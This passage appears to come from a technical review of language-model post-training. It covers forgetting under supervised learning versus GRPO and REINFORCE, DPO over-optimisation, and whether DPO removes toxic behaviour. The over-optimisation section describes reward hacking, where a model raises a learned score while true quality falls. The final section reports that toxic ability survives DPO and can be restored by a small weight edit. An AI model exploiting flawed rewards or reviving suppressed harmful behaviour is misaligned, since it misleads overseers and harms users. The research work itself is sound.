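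The offline responses were both old and written by other models, and either property could have caused the forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) separated these two possible causes in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then tested each model on the other tasks, on mathematics and on two safety datasets. The table gives the change on the target task, then the average change on the other tests, in percentage points. The supervised runs used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

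| Model and training | Instructions | Knowledge | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, supervised | +25.2 / −27.8 | +11.1 / −38.5 | +25.5 / −36.4 |
| Llama 8B, REINFORCE | +17.8 / −7.7 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +7.5 / +0.8 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | +18.4 / −3.4 | +14.6 / +0.2 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, supervised | +24.2 / −5.6 | +9.4 / −14.6 | +10.4 / −29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, REINFORCE | +5.7 / −2.9 | +6.4 / +0.6 | +11.9 / +0.1 |
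| Qwen 7B, GRPO | +17.0 / −0.2 | +8.4 / −0.2 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that REINFORCE without a negative gradient causes about as little forgetting as GRPO. That holds for knowledge and arithmetic, although REINFORCE also learned less on those tasks, which may have helped it keep older skills. On instruction following, REINFORCE forgot more than GRPO and learned less, so the negative gradient may help a little there.

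Their clearest evidence comes from supervised learning on the model's own correct answers. When the starting model wrote all the answers in advance, training still caused severe forgetting. When Qwen models wrote new answers at the start of each epoch, they forgot little or nothing and matched or exceeded the accuracy of supervised learning on the larger model's answers. Neither version has a negative gradient and both use the model's own answers, so the benefit seems to come from fresh samples. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models learned instruction following.

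### Does distance from the starting model explain forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on how far the policy has moved on the *new* task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

This divergence averages over the starting model's responses, whereas the usual penalty averages over the trained model's. It grows when the trained model stops giving answers that the starting model often gave. A quadratic function of the divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image classifier. Measures of how much the classifier's weights had changed explained at most 58%.

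The classifier had to identify whether a digit was even or odd, and could answer with any digit of the right parity. Supervised learning on the labels closest to the starting model's own predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Offline data can therefore work well if learning from them requires little change to the model.

To see why on-policy training tends to stay close to the starting model, suppose answers A and B are both correct, and the starting model writes A 40% of the time, B 10% and wrong answers 50%. The table compares three ways to reach 99% accuracy.

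| Policy | A | B | Wrong | KL from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest possible | 0.792 | 0.198 | 0.01 | 1.61 |
| Small on-policy steps, independent logits | 0.958 | 0.032 | 0.01 | 1.72 |
| Imitation of a teacher that writes B | 0.010 | 0.980 | 0.01 | 3.20 |

On-policy training mostly reinforces answer A, which the model already writes, while training on the teacher's data replaces it. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training reaches the fully correct policy closest to the starting model, but the proof requires each update to fit the current correct samples almost completely. Smaller updates favour the more likely correct answer, so training ends somewhat further from the starting model. The theorem also measures KL divergence in the opposite direction, though both directions give the same closest policy here.

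The theory does not easily explain Chen and colleagues' result for answers written in advance. Those answers contain A and B in the starting model's proportions, so with unlimited data, supervised learning on them would end at the closest policy. In practice, supervised learning moved Llama-3.2-1B by a KL of 52.4 on instruction following, compared with 2.6 for GRPO. Each prompt had at most five answers, and the model probably overfitted to them.

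KL divergence also predicted forgetting less well in these experiments, with a correlation of 0.52. When Llama-3.2-1B learned general knowledge, training on its own old answers produced a KL divergence of 39.3 and lowered its scores on other tasks by 34.6 points. Training on the larger model's answers produced a higher divergence, 48.4, but lowered those scores by only 28.9 points.

*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports a similar exception for another measure of drift. In a small experiment, supervised learning and on-policy distillation, in which a teacher guides the model on its own samples, produced almost identical drift, but the supervised model retained 83% of its earlier performance and the distilled model 95%. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model kept more of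 its earlier ability after reinforcement learning than after supervised learning, despite a larger KL. This isn't a clean test of Shenfeld and colleagues' law, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL on the older tasks and started reinforcement learning from the supervised model.

Forgetting may depend more on what the model has to unlearn than on how far training moves the model overall. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that supervised data contains many tokens to which the model gives a low probability while being confident of another token. Excluding these tokens from training nearly eliminated forgetting, possibly because improbable tokens have the largest gradients. On-policy data contains few such tokens because the model rarely samples them.

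The match between teacher and student should then matter too. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that training on answers from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model. On GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark outside the training data, the Qwen model trained by supervised learning even beat the models trained with reinforcement learning.

Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the direction of KL. In their simulation, the policy is a mixture of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Minimising reverse KL moved the second curve to the new target and left the first almost intact, while minimising forward KL drew probability away from the first. With a single curve, however, minimising forward KL caused slightly less forgetting than minimising reverse KL.

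*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a related result for two-curve mixtures. Training with forward KL on new data alone drives the weight of the old curve to zero, whereas reverse KL towards a target that includes the old behaviour preserves it. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) argues that such a comparison changes the target as well as the divergence. The first paper's results support this objection, because forward KL also keeps 20% of the weight on the old curve if 20% of the training data show old behaviour.

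On-policy training does not always prevent forgetting. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, reinforcement learning also caused forgetting when the new target was far from anything the policy produced. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) tested Zhu and colleagues' weighting, which gives wrong answers ten times the weight of correct ones, and found that average accuracy fell within 300 steps, a decline Zhu and colleagues had not seen. The paper suggests that noisy gradients caused the decline. If so, a strong negative gradient can cause forgetting even on fresh samples.

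### Why can DPO get worse without a reward model?

Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps improving a learned measure of quality while true quality declines. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied it by using a "gold" reward model in place of human raters and training a second reward model on its labels. They optimised the second model's score, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the highest-scoring of several samples, and measured the gold score. Picking the best sample does not update the policy, so it optimises an imperfect score without a negative gradient.

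DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar decline. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, a third contrastive method, and tried seven values of β for each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the trained model moved away from the reference model, its win rate first rose and then fell.

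They fitted these win rates with Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning:

$$R(d) = d\,(a-b\log d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here $R$ is quality, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Under the formula, quality peaks at $\log d = a/b-1$, and the whole gain is gone at 7.4 times the KL of the peak. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in $d$ fit about as well as the formula. The data therefore support a rise and fall in quality but don't single out this formula.

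With weak KL constraints, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often did best after only a quarter of the first epoch, then got worse. They had not yet seen any pair twice, so repeated exposure can't explain the decline. It probably happens partly because the weight DPO gives each pair decays slowly when β is small. IPO, whose weight reaches zero at a target margin, was less prone to over-optimisation, and the largest IPO model showed little or none. The smallest models deteriorated almost immediately.

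DPO can over-optimise on fixed data because its loss does not limit the probability of responses outside the training pairs. The policy is also the reward model, so if it assigns too high a reward to one of these responses, it generates that response more often.

Rafailov and colleagues tested this with a small recurrent network that chose paths through a tree. The data contained one preference between two paths, but all three methods moved substantial probability to paths outside the pair.

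The usual training measures did not show when the win rate peaked. For DPO and SLiC, the loss and the accuracy in ranking pairs had little relation to the win rate. The likelihood of the preferred responses fell while the summaries improved and kept falling as the summaries got worse. Developers therefore have to judge newly generated answers to know when to stop training. Penalising length did not prevent the decline, although smaller models had relied more on length.

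All three methods are offline and have a negative gradient, so this study cannot separate the effects of the two. Geng and colleagues' experiment with bold headings comes closer to separating them. DPO produced far more headings than the preferred responses contained, while supervised learning on the same responses did not. This suggests that the negative gradient caused the excess, although scoring fresh samples during training might have prevented it.

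The decline need not be steep. In Li and colleagues' later experiments, tripling DPO's training budget hardly lowered the quality of the answers.

### Does training remove unwanted behaviour?

Supervised learning on good responses never shows the model that a particular bad response is bad. As in the earlier four-response example, this training barely lowers the logit of an improbable bad response and can make that response more likely.

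Supervised learning trains a model to predict each token from the tokens before it. If the good data contain no insults, this can make the first word of an insult less likely, but it never trains the model on what should follow that word. The model can therefore still complete an insult when the prompt contains the start of one. DPO does train on those contexts when its rejected responses include insults.

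GRPO lowers the probability of bad responses that the model itself writes, but it can miss rare ones. With 4,096 responses per round, a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 responses appears about once in 24 rounds.

Training that directly targets a behaviour may still leave the model able to produce it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to train GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) to avoid toxic text. The preferred responses were the model's own most likely continuations of Wikipedia sentences, and the rejected ones came from the same model steered towards toxicity. Training lowered the model's average toxicity score on difficult prompts from 0.453 to 0.208.

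The researchers had first located weight vectors that promote toxic words when the hidden state activates them. DPO barely changed these vectors, which kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals. It made small changes across many layers, which shifted the hidden states so that they activated the vectors less. A small edit to the trained model's weights brought the toxicity score back to 0.458. This reversal is stronger evidence that the model kept its ability to produce toxic text than the similarity of the weights is, because small changes in many weights could in principle have destroyed that ability.

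Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three newer models of 2 to 8 billion parameters in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* They took each model before DPO and set selected neurons to the activity levels they had after DPO. Changing the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts in neurons across the network, including ones that promote the opposite of toxicity. Changing four much larger groups of neurons together reduced toxicity more than DPO in two models and slightly less in the other two.

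Their results correct the explanation of how DPO avoids toxic text, but they don't show that DPO removes the ability to produce it. The weight vectors again stayed almost the same. Neither study trained a model only on the preferred responses or used fresh samples, so we can't attribute the bypass to the negative gradient or to offline data.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) suggests that training can suppress untargeted behaviour without a negative gradient. Supervised learning on a narrower range of data quickly suppressed behaviour outside that range, while the internal representations changed much more slowly. The paper uses this difference to explain why other prompts can bring back abilities that fine-tuning seemed to have removed. In its account, longer training eventually erodes the representations too, as noise from many updates accumulates.

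On-policy training may preserve unwanted abilities even better, for the same reason it preserves useful ones. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a scale where 1 means identical structure, models trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and models trained with supervised learning scored 0.56, at similar accuracy on the new task. They did not test whether an unwanted behaviour was easier to recover from the models trained with reinforcement learning.
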